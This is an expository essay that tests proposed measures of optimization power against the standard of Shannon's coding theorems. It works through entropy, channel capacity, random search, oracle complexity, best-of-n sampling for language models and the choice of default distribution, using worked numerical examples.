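# Do measures of optimization power, agency and power-seeking have anything like Shannon's coding theorems?

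## What a coding theorem proves, and how to test a measure against it

Information theory is the mathematics of storing messages compactly and sending them reliably over unreliable lines. Claude Shannon founded it in 1948 with *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, and its central results are coding theorems. A coding theorem proves that a particular quantity is the limit on how well a practical task can be done. The proof has two parts. The achievability proof shows that some method reaches the limit, or gets as close to it as one likes. The converse shows that no method of the permitted kind can do better than the limit. An engineer can therefore calculate the best possible performance before building anything.

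Other researchers have since proposed measures of how strongly a system optimizes (steers the world towards outcomes that rank high on some scale), how goal-directed it is, and how much power it holds. Several of these measures reuse Shannon's formulas, and many use his unit, the bit. A measure can reuse a formula without having a coding theorem, and checking whether it has one requires some knowledge of what Shannon proved.

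### Entropy, KL divergence, mutual information and capacity

Take a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D, each independently of the last, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An outcome of probability p has a surprisal of log₂(1/p) bits, so an A is worth 1 bit, a B 2 bits, and a C or a D 3 bits each. The entropy of the source, written H, is the average surprisal:

H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter.

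Four equally likely letters would have an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four letters. A source that emitted only A would have an entropy of zero.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how many extra bits per symbol a code needs, on average, when it is designed for the wrong probabilities. If the true probabilities are p and the believed ones are q, it is the average, under p, of log₂(p/q). Suppose an engineer believes that the four letters are equally likely and gives each a two-digit binary label. Every letter then takes 2 binary digits, when a code designed for the true probabilities would average 1.75. The difference, 0.25 bits, is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the uniform one. *A Unified Framework for Problems on Guessing, Source Coding and Task Partitioning* (Kumar, Sunny and colleagues, 2019) describes KL divergence as the penalty for not knowing the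 true distribution. The penalty can change when the true and believed distributions are swapped. Tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time take an average of 0.531 extra bits each under a code made for a fair coin, while fair tosses take 0.737 extra bits under a code made for the 90% coin.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a sender transmits a bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, over a line that flips one bit in ten. Before it arrives, the receiver has 1 bit of uncertainty about it. Afterwards the receiver is 90% sure, and the remaining uncertainty is the entropy of a 90/10 coin, 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits. The mutual information between the sent and received bits is therefore 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

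Although nine bits in ten arrive intact, the answer is less than 0.9 because the receiver does not know which bits are wrong. Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 bits a second and garbles 1% of them. Subtracting the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what was sent gives a rate of 919 bits a second. The first impulse, he wrote, is to subtract the number of errors instead, which gives 990. But that method would also give 500 bits a second for a line of pure noise, since half the digits come out right by chance. The correct rate for that line is zero, because the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin with no line at all.

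The capacity of a channel is the largest mutual information between input and output that any input distribution yields. For the line that flips 10% of its bits, the best distribution makes 0s and 1s equally likely, which gives a capacity of 0.531 bits per use. If 90% of the inputs were 1s, the mutual information would be only 0.211 bits per use.

### The source coding theorem

So far these are four definitions with some appealing arithmetic. Entropy becomes a limit when the task is compression, which means recording what a source emits in as few binary digits as possible while letting a reader recover every letter. Shannon's source coding theorem sets the limit at an average of H digits per letter. For the four-letter source, writing A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111 reaches this limit exactly, with an average of 1.75 digits per letter.

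The converse has to cover every code that can be decoded without ambiguity, including those nobody has thought of. As Kumar and colleagues explain, all such codes satisfy the Kraft–McMillan inequality, meaning that the sum of 2^(−length) over all the codewords is at most 1. Shorter codewords add more to this sum, which limits how many a code can have. The terms of the sum behave like probabilities, so a code's lengths imply a probability for each codeword, such as 1/8 for a codeword of three binary digits. The average length equals the entropy H plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the implied ones, plus a little more if the sum is less than 1. Since KL divergence is never negative, no unambiguous code has an average length below H.

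The proof of achievability uses a code whose built-in probabilities match the true ones, up to rounding. It gives a message of probability p a codeword of log₂(1/p) digits, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding adds less than one digit per message, but that is a lot if each message is a single letter. The 90/10 coin has an entropy of 0.469 bits, yet a code that handles one toss at a time must use a whole digit for each, more than double the entropy. Tosses can instead be coded in blocks. Coding them in pairs, with 0 for two heads, 10 and 110 for the mixed pairs and 111 for two tails, reduces the average to 0.645 digits per toss. With blocks of N letters, rounding adds less than 1/N of a digit per letter, so blocks of a hundred tosses need fewer than 0.479 digits per toss on average. Longer blocks also mean more delay, because the encoder has to wait for each block to fill.

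Long blocks also explain why an average sets the limit. The four-letter source has 2²⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 letters, but nearly all the probability falls on those with roughly 50 As, 25 Bs and so on. There are about 2¹⁷⁵ of these strings, each with a probability of about one in 2¹⁷⁵ (the approximation is in the exponent, and it improves with length). The coder can mostly ignore the rest. Shannon proved that as the strings get longer, this set grows at the same rate whether it has to cover half of the probability or 99.99% of it. If the rate depended on the fraction covered, the task would have a different limit for each fraction instead of a single one.

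### The channel coding theorem

The second task is sending bits through noise. MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) introduces it with a disk drive that flips 10% of the bits it stores. The obvious remedy is to store every bit three times and take a majority vote, which cuts the error rate to about 3% but also cuts the disk's useful capacity to a third. A commercial drive needs an error rate of about one in 10¹⁵, which would take about sixty copies of each bit. This suggests that perfect reliability would need infinitely many copies, reducing the rate (the fraction of stored bits that carry data) to zero.

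Shannon described this expectation and proved it false. For every rate below capacity, there are codes that make errors as rare as desired, but no code can do this above capacity. For the 10% drive, each bit needs only 1/0.531 stored digits, or slightly under two.

Counting makes both halves of the theorem plausible. If a sender transmits a block of 1,000 digits down the 10% line, about 100 digits will flip, and there are roughly 2⁴⁶⁹ ways to choose which 100. So for each transmitted block, the receiver might see any of about 2⁴⁶⁹ blocks, out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in all. The receiver can tell messages apart only if these sets hardly overlap, and there is room for at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰/2⁴⁶⁹ = 2⁵³¹ of them. This limit of 531 bits per thousand digits is the gist of the converse. Shannon's own argument is shorter. If a sender could send C + a bits per use and leave the receiver with less than a bits of uncertainty,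 the mutual information would exceed C, which is by definition its maximum.

Achievability was the surprising half, because fans that fit by volume may still not fit in practice. Shannon chose the codewords at random. Suppose the sender has 2⁵⁰⁰ messages, which is a rate of 0.5. The receiver looks among the 2⁴⁶⁹ blocks that could have led to the one that arrived, and the expected number of wrong codewords there is 2⁵⁰⁰ × 2⁴⁶⁹ / 2¹⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻³¹, or less than a billionth. At least one code must do as well as the average over all random codes. The proof does not identify that code, and Shannon conceded that it shares some of the deficiencies of a pure existence proof.

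A code can approach capacity with few errors only if its blocks are long, so the sender must be able to wait. In a block of 1,000 digits, the number of flips typically falls within ten or so of 100, and a code with a rate of 0.5 has room for only about 110. More than one block in ten would therefore be decoded wrongly. In a block of 100,000 digits, the same proportional margin is over ten standard deviations wide, so such failures practically never happen.

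Richard Hamming's block code shows how much we can predict from a channel's capacity. It adds three check digits to every four message digits and corrects any single flip among the seven. Its rate is 4/7, or 0.571, just above the 10% line's capacity of 0.531, so no code with this rate can bring errors near zero on that line. Hamming's code fails on the roughly 15% of blocks that have two or more flips. Shannon also described an artificial channel that flips at most one digit in each block of seven, with all eight possibilities equally likely. Its capacity is exactly 4/7, and Hamming's code corrects every error on it.

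### The axioms, and Shannon's opinion of them

Shannon had introduced entropy differently, by listing three properties that a measure of uncertainty ought to have. It should vary continuously with the probabilities. When all outcomes are equally likely, it should increase with their number. And if a choice is split into two successive choices, the total uncertainty should equal the uncertainty of the first choice plus the average uncertainty of the second. His example was a choice among three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The same choice can be made by tossing a fair coin to decide whether to take the first outcome and, if not, choosing between the other two at odds of two to one. The entropy is 1.459 bits either way.

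The proof starts with equally likely outcomes. A choice among sᵐ of them is equivalent to m successive choices among s, so by the third property its uncertainty is m times that of a single choice among s. Together with the second property, this means that uncertainty must be proportional to the logarithm of the number of outcomes. Combining equally likely outcomes into groups of different sizes extends the result to all rational probabilities, and continuity extends it to irrational ones. The entropy formula is therefore the only one with all three properties, up to the choice of unit.

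Many later measures are justified only by a derivation of this kind. But Shannon wrote that the theorem and its assumptions were in no way necessary to his theory and served mainly to make his definitions plausible: "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications." For the noisy channel, he called the coding results the main justification for the definition of capacity.

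A 1961 result supported his view. The Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi weakened the third property, requiring only that the uncertainties of two independent choices add up, which sounds just as reasonable. As Kumar and colleagues recount, a whole family of measures then qualifies, the Rényi entropies H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ p^α, one for each positive α other than 1, with Shannon's entropy as the limit when α approaches 1. For the four-letter source, the entropy of order 1/2 is 1.87 bits, Shannon's is 1.75 and that of order 2 is 1.54. The weaker properties don't determine which value is right, because that depends on what question the value is meant to answer, and nobody has specified one yet.

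### Two measures that got their tasks later

L. L. Campbell posed such a question in 1965. Average length is the wrong thing to minimize when a single very long codeword does damage, for instance by overflowing a buffer. Campbell instead used a penalty that grows exponentially with length. He minimized (1/ρ) log₂ of the average of 2^(ρL), where L is the length of the codeword and ρ sets how heavily long codewords are penalized. The limit is the Rényi entropy of order 1/(1 + ρ). *Improved Bounds on Lossless Source Coding and Guessing Moments via Rényi Measures* (2018) states that suitable codes for long sequences come as close to that entropy as desired, and that no uniquely decodable code gets below it.

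With ρ = 1, the Rényi entropy has order 1/2. For the four-letter source, the code 0, 10, 110, 111 now scores exactly 2, the same as the plain two-digit labelling that it beat on average length. Coding in long blocks approaches the limit of 1.87. *Source coding with escort distributions and Renyi entropy bounds* (2011) calls this coding theorem an overlooked result, though it was the first to give Rényi entropy an operational meaning.

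A second task is to guess a letter that somebody has drawn by asking "Is it A?", "Is it B?" until the answer is yes. In 1994 James Massey used Shannon's entropy to prove a lower bound on the average number of questions. Two years later Erdal Arıkan found that the Rényi entropy was the right quantity. His bounds are loose for a single letter. For the four-letter source, guessing in order of probability takes 1.875 questions on average. The logarithm of that average is 0.91, and the bounds put it between 0.81 and 1.87. But when the guesser has to find a string of letters, the gap between the bounds grows only like the logarithm of the string's length. The gap per letter therefore vanishes for long strings, and both bounds, measured per letter, approach the Rényi entropy of order 1/2.

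Another version of the result doesn't need long strings. If the guesser draws each guess afresh, with no memory of earlier ones, the smallest possible average number of guesses is exactly 2 to the power of that same entropy, or 3.66 for the four-letter source. The guesser achieves this by drawing each letter with probability proportional to the square root of its true probability. Drawing letters at their true probabilities takes 4 guesses on average, the same as drawing them uniformly.

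The VC dimension has a similar history in machine learning theory. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced it around 1970 to measure how rich a family of yes-or-no rules is. A family shatters a set of points if its rules can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of those points. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the family shatters. Rules of the form "yes if the number lies between two cut-offs" can shatter two points on a line but not three, because no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so d = 2.

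On its own this is a fact of combinatorics. During the 1980s learning theorists tied it to the task of finding, from random labelled examples, a rule that with probability at least 1 − δ errs on at most a fraction ε of new cases. When some rule in the family is perfectly accurate, the number of examples that suffices is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε. For any family with at least a few rules, there are also cases in which every learner needs at least a fixed fraction of that number. If d is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every case. The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor, though the last logarithmic gap between them closed only in 2016. The match is looser than Shannon's and concerns the worst case, but it gives the dimension a meaning, because a family with twice the dimension needs about twice the data.

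### Five questions and five grades

These cases suggest a way to examine any proposed measure.

1. Is the task stated without the measure? Somebody who has never heard of entropy can understand "use as few digits as you can and lose nothing".
2. What resource does the task count? It may be digits per letter, uses of a line, guesses or labelled examples. A number of bits that counts no bits of anything has no answer here.
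3. Is there a method that reaches the limit, or comes as close as one likes?
4. Is there a proof that nothing permitted beats it? The permission needs spelling out. Codes that a reader cannot decode get below H easily.
5. Do the two meet at the measure, and across many problems?

The last question guards against a coincidental match. All Rényi entropies, including Shannon's, are equal when outcomes are equally likely, as with fair coins and dice, so only a source with unequal probabilities can distinguish them. A task that passes all five questions is an anchor task for the measure, meaning that the task is defined without reference to the measure but its exact limit is the measure.

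Most proposals have only part of the support that a coding theorem provides. The table names the five grades of support and gives an example of each from information theory.

| Grade | What supports the measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | Both halves proved, and they meet at the measure | Entropy as the limit of compression |
| One-sided | Only one half proved | Shannon's entropy as a lower bound on guesses |
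| Defined by its task | The measure is simply a task's score | The average number of guesses, if offered as a measure of secrecy |
| Axiomatic | A derivation from listed properties | The Rényi entropies between 1961 and 1965 |
| Intuitive | Examples alone | Counting 990 bits a second through a line with 1% errors |

The VC dimension counts as matched, with a note that the match is up to a constant. A measure can also have different grades for different tasks, as Shannon's entropy does in the table. A measure defined by its task can still be good. Its meaning is clear from the start, but no theorem has added anything to it. For example, someone who wants to know the average number of guesses still has to calculate it directly. Entropy, by contrast, is useful because a quick sum over probabilities determines how well the best possible code can do.

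Expressing a measure in bits does not show that it has a coding theorem, because the base-2 logarithm of any positive number can be given in bits. For example, the price of a 1,024-dollar coffee machine comes to ten bits, although the machine does not contain ten bits of anything.

A researcher may also take the formula for mutual information, call one variable "goal" and the other "behaviour", and cite Shannon. The formula applies to any two correlated variables, and astronomers use it to study galaxies. But the channel theorem is about a sender and a receiver who agree on a code in advance and use the channel many times in long blocks. A single agent that acts once, by a fixed rule, has no code to choose. To use the theorem there, someone has to prove it again for the new setting or show that the setting is equivalent to Shannon's.

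The hardest case to spot is a true lower bound that the actual value can exceed by any amount, because the theorem is real. Massey's lower bound on the average number of guesses is an example. Suppose one password has probability 0.95 and 2²⁰ others (about a million) share the remaining 0.05 equally. The entropy is only 1.29 bits, but the average number of guesses is about 26,000. Making the rare passwords rarer and more numerous can raise that average without limit while the entropy stays below 2 bits. A low Shannon entropy therefore doesn't guarantee a low average number of guesses. The Rényi entropy of order 1/2 tracks the average better. For this source it is 15.7 bits, and 2 to that power is about 53,000, roughly twice the true average.

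### What the test can and cannot decide

Some good measures, such as expected utility, have no anchor task. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a representation theorem about preferences among gambles. Suppose a person can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, has preferences that vary without jumps, and keeps the same preference between two gambles when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Then there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem does not show that expected utility is the limit on any task. Economists have still built on it for eighty years, and someone who defends an axiomatic measure of agency or power can fairly ask why that measure should face a stricter standard.

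The representation theorem does more than list attractive properties. It shows that if a person's choices meet certain conditions, which an observer can check, one function summarizes all of those choices. Conditions on the measure itself, like Rényi's or Shannon's, don't connect it to anything outside it in this way. But the representation theorem still delivers less than a coding theorem. It leaves the zero and the unit of utility open, so "twice as much utility" has no meaning, whereas a source with twice the entropy needs twice as many digits. Ranking options doesn't require meaningful ratios, but anyone who reports that one system has 20 bits of something and another has 10 is claiming such a ratio and needs to explain what difference the extra ten bits would make.

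The test shows whether a number is the exact limit of a stated task, how much one more unit changes what is achievable in that task, and which of two rival formulas fits which task. Campbell, for example, showed that Rényi entropy gives the limit when the penalty on codeword length is exponential, while Shannon entropy remains the limit when it is linear. The test doesn't show whether the task matters, or whether the measure matches the ordinary meaning of "agent" or "power". Shannon's theory likewise leaves out the meaning of messages, and treats a love letter and a line of gibberish alike if they are equally probable. Failing to find a task also doesn't prove that none exists. Campbell's result came four years after the Rényi entropies were introduced, and the guessing result came thirty-five years after their introduction.

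### An agent that is right nine times in ten

Every measure can be calculated for one small example. The state of the world is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent takes an action, also 0 or 1, which matches the state with probability 0.9 in either state. The two combinations where they match therefore have probability 0.45 each, and the two where they differ have probability 0.05 each. It makes no difference whether the agent sees the state correctly but sometimes takes the wrong action, or always acts on what a faulty sensor reports. A blind policy, one that does not depend on the state, matches the state half the time.

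Formally this is the 10% line again, with the state as input and the action as output, so the mutual information between state and action is 0.531 bits. Suppose an onlooker has a long record of the actions and wants to recover the states. Shannon proved that 0.469 bits per case from a helper who sees both are enough, and that fewer are not. Without the record, the onlooker would need 1 bit per case. The record therefore saves 0.531 bits per case, which is the mutual information.

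However, it is the onlooker who gains here. How often the agent is right and how much it wins by being right are not part of that task, and connecting bits with losses takes a further result, the rate-distortion theorem. Because the example is symmetric, 0.531 is at once the mutual information, the capacity of the line, and the KL divergence of a 90/10 coin from a fair one, so two measures may agree on it and still be different measures. If the state were 1 nine times in ten and the agent were as accurate as before in each state, the mutual information would drop to 0.211 bits, while the capacity would stay at 0.531.

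## Bits of optimization and the cost of random search

In the post *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and its dangers, proposed a measure of how strongly a process optimizes. The process can be a person, a computer program or natural selection. The measure is the base-2 logarithm of one over the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the process's preferences, as the outcome that occurred. He wrote that a process that exerts 20 bits can hit a one-in-a-million target.

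In a smaller example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), someone achieves the second best of eight equally likely outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the achievement scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst 0. Only the ranking matters, so the score is the same whether the second best is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the third.

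If the outcomes are not equally likely, a probability replaces the fraction. It comes from the default distribution, which describes how likely each outcome would be if the supposed optimizer were absent or did nothing in particular. The bits of optimization in an outcome x are then

OP(x) = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as x).

When an action can lead to several outcomes, *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores it by the average of their bits. In the running example, an agent's action matches a fair binary state 90% of the time. Suppose a match is the better outcome and the default is a blind policy, which matches half the time. A match then scores 1 bit, and a miss scores 0 because every outcome is at least as good as a miss. The agent averages 0.9 bits.

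However, the blind policy averages 0.5 bits on the same scale, even though it doesn't aim for any particular outcome. This baseline also varies by problem. It is 1.09 bits with eight equally likely outcomes and 1.44 bits with a continuous range of outcomes, so an average of 0.9 bits would be a good result in one problem and worse than chance in another.

### What random search costs

Bits of optimization do have a natural task, which is to find an outcome at least as good as one whose quality is known. The searcher can only draw from the default distribution, check the result, and draw again if it falls short. Every draw counts equally, so the resource is the number of draws. Both the task and the resource can be understood without knowing what bits of optimization are.

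Let w be the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the target. Random search finds such an outcome in 1/w = 2^OP draws on average, which gives the achievability half of a coding theorem. Matching the second best of eight outcomes therefore takes 4 draws on average, and matching a 20-bit outcome takes about a million.

The converse holds for any rule for when to stop drawing. Each new draw has the same chance w of success whatever the earlier ones produced, so the expected number of successes is w times the expected number of draws. If the rule stops only after a success, the expected number of successes is at least 1, so the expected number of draws is at least 1/w. For a fixed number n of draws, the chance of at least one success is at most the sum of their separate chances, n × 2^(−OP). A thousand draws therefore have less than a one in a thousand chance of hitting a 20-bit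 target.

The theorem's two halves agree exactly, without long blocks or unspecified constants, so the measure counts as matched under the five questions. But the theorem is nearly trivial, because an event of probability w takes 1/w attempts on average and the logarithm only changes the units. It is not surprising in the way Shannon's channel theorem was, which overturned what engineers believed about noise.

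The conversion from bits to expected draws also applies to single outcomes rather than to an agent's average score. When the running agent matches the state, random search needs 2 draws on average to do as well, and when it misses, 1 draw is enough. The mean number of draws is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, while 2 to the power of the agent's average score is 1.87. The gap is small here, but it can be infinite. Suppose we draw a number at random between 0 and 1, then keep drawing until another is at least as high. The first number has a 1/(k + 1) chance of still being the highest after k further draws. These chances add up to infinity, so the average wait is infinite, even though the first number's average score is only 1.44 bits. An agent's average score therefore gives only a lower bound on the mean number of draws, just as Shannon's entropy gives a lower bound on the number of guesses.

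Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, study redrawing, which they call "rewind-and-repeat", as a way to get better answers from a language model. They show that its outcomes have a KL divergence from the default of exactly log(1/w), the number of bits of optimization at the threshold. No other way of always landing above the threshold has a smaller divergence. They also found that the number of draws is enough to estimate this divergence. Each run that takes M draws gives a sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), and the average of these sums over many runs is the KL divergence in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits).

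### Locks, slopes and oracles

The converse covers only methods that draw afresh from the default and do nothing else. It fails even for a searcher who just skips outcomes already tried. With eight outcomes, that searcher needs 3 draws on average, instead of 4, to do at least as well as the second best.

Structure in the problem can weaken the link between bits and search effort far more. Suppose a lock has 20 two-way switches and opens at only one of its 1,048,576 settings, so opening it scores 20 bits. Someone who tries settings at random needs about a million attempts. If the lock consists of two halves of ten switches, and each half clicks when it is set correctly, trying random settings for one half and then the other takes about 2,048 attempts. If every switch clicks separately, 20 tests are enough. The score is 20 bits in all three cases, because the outcome, the preferences and the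 default distribution are the same.

The lock example has a parallel in language models. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) compares scoring a text symbol by symbol with scoring it in whole blocks. To come equally close to the best distribution, the block method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with block length. The symbol method avoids those extra samples, but it has to run the scoring program at every step.

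Yudkowsky knew that real optimizers exploit structure. In *Optimization* he answered the creationist argument that shaking a box of atoms would never produce a rabbit by pointing out that natural selection keeps lucky accidents and builds on them, so random shuffling is the wrong comparison. His measure still relies on that comparison. It measures how rarely shuffling would have produced the rabbit, not the resources evolution used or the minimum any process would need.

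Readers objected on this ground from the start. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky's fuller account of the measure, one reader complained that it makes no reference to the number of trials. Another compared a landscape with one hill to a landscape with many. The highest points may be equally rare in both, but a simple hill climber reaches the top only in the first. Yudkowsky replied that he was not trying to measure effort or to describe how a space looks to a particular searcher.

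The discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) gives a clearer example using two problems. The first is to find the number that gives a required total when added to a known one, and the second is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. With 300 binary digits in the first and 300 variables in the second, each can have exactly one solution among 2³⁰⁰ candidates, so a solution to either scores 300 bits. Subtraction solves the first immediately, but no known method for the second is fast on every such formula.

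Yudkowsky's remedy was to divide the bits by the resources used, and he called the result intelligence. This ratio distinguishes random search from the switch-by-switch method. Random search gains about 10 bits from a thousand draws and 20 from a million, so its ratio falls from 0.01 bits per draw to 0.00002, while the switch-by-switch method gains one bit per test. But the ratio has no coding theorem either. Finding its maximum for a given problem would require working out the smallest number of steps the problem allows, and the limit would come from that number.

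The theory of such smallest numbers is called oracle complexity. Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin began it in the 1970s, and *Information-Based Complexity, Feedback and Dynamics in Convex Programming* (Raginsky and Rakhlin, 2010) rebuilt part of it with Shannon's tools. An algorithm has to find the lowest point of an unknown function. It queries an oracle about one point at a time and gets back information such as the function's height and slope there, possibly with random errors. The complexity of a class of functions is the smallest number of queries with which some algorithm, with no limit on computation, gets within ε of the minimum for every function in the class. The oracle's replies can usually depend only on how the function behaves near the queried point, because an oracle that revealed the whole function would make the count meaningless.

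In their opening example, the functions are the parabolas ½(x − θ)², with θ unknown between 0 and 1. Without errors, one query at 0 is enough, because the slope there is −θ. If the errors have variance σ², the number of queries needed for an expected shortfall of ε is proportional to σ²/ε. Averaging achieves this, since the average of T slope readings locates θ well enough for an expected shortfall of σ²/(2T).

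Raginsky and Rakhlin prove the converse by reducing optimization to identification. They choose M functions such that no point nearly minimizes more than one of them, so an algorithm that succeeds on all of them in effect identifies which one it was given. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, implies that identifying the function with few errors takes nearly log₂ M bits of mutual information between the function and the replies. Noise limits how many bits each reply can supply, which sets a minimum number of queries. Raginsky and Rakhlin also find diminishing returns in many such problems, because the useful signal in a reply weakens relative to the noise as the algorithm approaches the minimum.

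Algorithms match these limits up to a constant, and the limits hold for methods much cleverer than random search. But they differ from Yudkowsky's number. Suppose ε is 0.00005, which for the parabolas means landing within 0.01 of θ. A uniformly random point does so about one time in fifty, so the outcome scores 5.6 bits, and a random searcher able to recognize success would need about 50 draws. An algorithm that reads slopes needs 1 query without noise, about 100 when σ is 0.1, and about 10,000 when σ is 1. A task that scores 5.6 bits can therefore be far easier than random search suggests, or far harder when noise obscures whether a point is good. Raginsky and Rakhlin warn that the word "information" in their field's name means what an algorithm knows in advance and what it is allowed to learn, not Shannon's quantity.

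### Best-of-n sampling

With language models, people search in practice by sampling from a default distribution. In best-of-n sampling, a developer samples n answers to the same prompt, and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. The default distribution is the model's ordinary output, which anyone with access to the model can sample.

Suppose a method picks the best of n = 16 draws, and scores are continuous, so no two answers tie. Three measures of the optimization give different numbers of bits. The first is the largest increase in any answer's log probability. The very best answers become 16 times as probable as they were by default, and no answer gains more than that, so this is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The second is the KL divergence from the default, which averages the log of the change in probability over the answers the method returns. The usual formula for it is ln n − (n − 1)/n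 nats, or 2.65 bits. The third, the expected bits of optimization, is the highest at (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16)/ln 2 = 4.88 bits, though a single draw would already average 1.44.

The table compares best-of-16 with two versions of the redrawing method. The win rate is how often a method's answer outscores an ordinary one.

| Method | Average draws | KL divergence (bits) | Expected bits of optimization | Win rate |
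|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary draw | 1 | 0 | 1.44 | 50% |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 2.65 | 4.88 | 94.1% |
| Redraw until in the top 16% | 6.3 | 2.65 | 4.09 | 92.0% |
| Redraw until in the top 1/16 | 16 | 4 | 5.44 | 96.9% |

Developers watch the KL divergence because a model that stays close to its default tends to keep its other abilities. Best-of-16 wins more often than redrawing for the same divergence, but less often for the same number of draws. Beirami and colleagues reach this conclusion in general, so the better optimizer depends on whether draws or divergence are more limited.

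*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the highest win rate possible at each level of KL divergence. The best method multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(cQ), where Q is the fraction of the original model's answers that it beats and c sets how far the new model may drift from the original. At 2.65 bits of divergence, this method wins 94.13% of the time and best-of-16 wins 94.12%. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-2 wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum is 67.6%. The paper proves both that no method can exceed this limit and that the best method reaches it, and the simpler best-of-n method comes close. The limit relates win rate to KL divergence and does not involve bits of optimization.

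The formula ln n − (n − 1)/n assumes continuous scores. In general it is only an upper bound on the divergence, and it can be wrong by any amount. Many researchers had used it as the exact divergence before Beirami and colleagues checked it. Their counterexample, which is also the default in the running example, is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-16 returns the better output practically every time, so its divergence is just under 1 bit, instead of the 2.65 bits the formula gives. The divergence cannot exceed 1 bit for any n. Since ties count as half a win, the win rate cannot exceed 75%. The running agent, which is right 90% of the time, falls between best-of-3 (87.5%) and best-of-4 (93.75%).

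Results for average reward are similar to those for win rate. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text, best-of-n becomes equivalent to reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence. In numerical trials with random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the divergence between the two methods' outputs did not exceed 0.01 for any n up to 1,000.

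All of this assumes that the scoring program is right, but it is usually another trained model, and it makes mistakes. The more answers a developer samples, the more likely it is that one with an undeserved high score wins. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in the style of oracle complexity, where a method can only sample answers and look up their scores and probabilities. It proves that any such method must lose some true quality. In the worst case the loss is at least a quarter of √C times the typical scoring error, where C measures how thinly the default covers the answers of the rival the method has to match. A rival that always returned one of the top 1% of ordinary answers would have a C of 100, so the worst-case loss would be at least 2.5 times the scoring error. Best-of-n can do worse than the best method, and beyond some point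 its answers get worse as n increases.

Sriraman and Block (2026) asked the same question about win rate in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They found instead that best-of-n, with n well chosen, is optimal up to a logarithmic factor among methods that can only sample and score. To prove that no such method can do much better, they construct cases in which the scoring program undervalues a small set of answers that a good rival method returns often but the method in question returns rarely. Their guarantee for best-of-n uses a more general form of the converse for random search, which is that no way of choosing among n draws can make any set of outcomes more than n times as probable as it was by default. A method therefore needs about M draws to imitate a rival that makes some answers M times as probable, unless those answers make up only a small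 part of the rival's output. Adam Block and Yury Polyanskiy had already proved a precise version of this limit.

Sriraman and Block show that some problems do require about M draws. For example, suppose a model gives the same wrong answer all but one time in a million. A method that finds the right answer wins almost every comparison, and one that doesn't almost always ties, so a good win rate takes on the order of a million draws. If the scores are continuous instead, best-of-19 wins 95% of the time. An answer from the top thousandth (10 bits) wins 99.95% of comparisons. Getting one from the top millionth (20 bits) takes a thousand times as many draws and adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the win rate.

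They also propose a version of best-of-n that does not deteriorate with more draws. It picks at random from the top 1/M of the sampled answers, so with M = 16 and 160 draws, it returns one of the best ten. As the number of draws increases, the output approaches that of redrawing until an answer falls in the top 1/16. The threshold, here 4 bits, then limits how far scoring errors can be amplified, and further draws only make the method more accurate.

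### The choice of default

A language model has a clear default, but most optimizers don't. *Measuring Optimization Power* describes the score as relative to a prior measure. The score is how surprised someone would be by such a good outcome if they assumed no optimization process was present.

In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader objected that this makes the score depend on what the observer knows. Someone who understands an agent well expects it to succeed, so its success is no longer improbable and the agent seems to be less of an optimizer. A programmer who knew where an optimization algorithm would end up would have to say that it wasn't optimizing. Another reader answered that the measure is meant to calculate surprise relative to a prior that assumes no optimizer is present, so what the observer knows about the real agent doesn't affect the score.

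This reply answers the objection as stated, because in the running example the default probability of a match stays at 0.5 however well somebody understands the agent. But it doesn't settle what would happen without the agent. If a crude device that is right 80% of the time would take over, a match counts as only 0.32 bits, and the agent averages 0.29. If the replacement would be right 10% of the time, the agent averages 2.99 bits. A third reader argued that choosing the correct default is the entire problem, using the example of getting a taco, which takes little optimization in Berkeley and a great deal in a desert.

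Counting outcomes doesn't avoid the choice, because the count depends on how finely we divide them. If we divide the best of the eight outcomes into eight varieties, there are fifteen outcomes in all. Nine of them are now at least as good as the original second best, counting itself, so its score drops from 2 bits to 0.74 although nothing in the world has changed.

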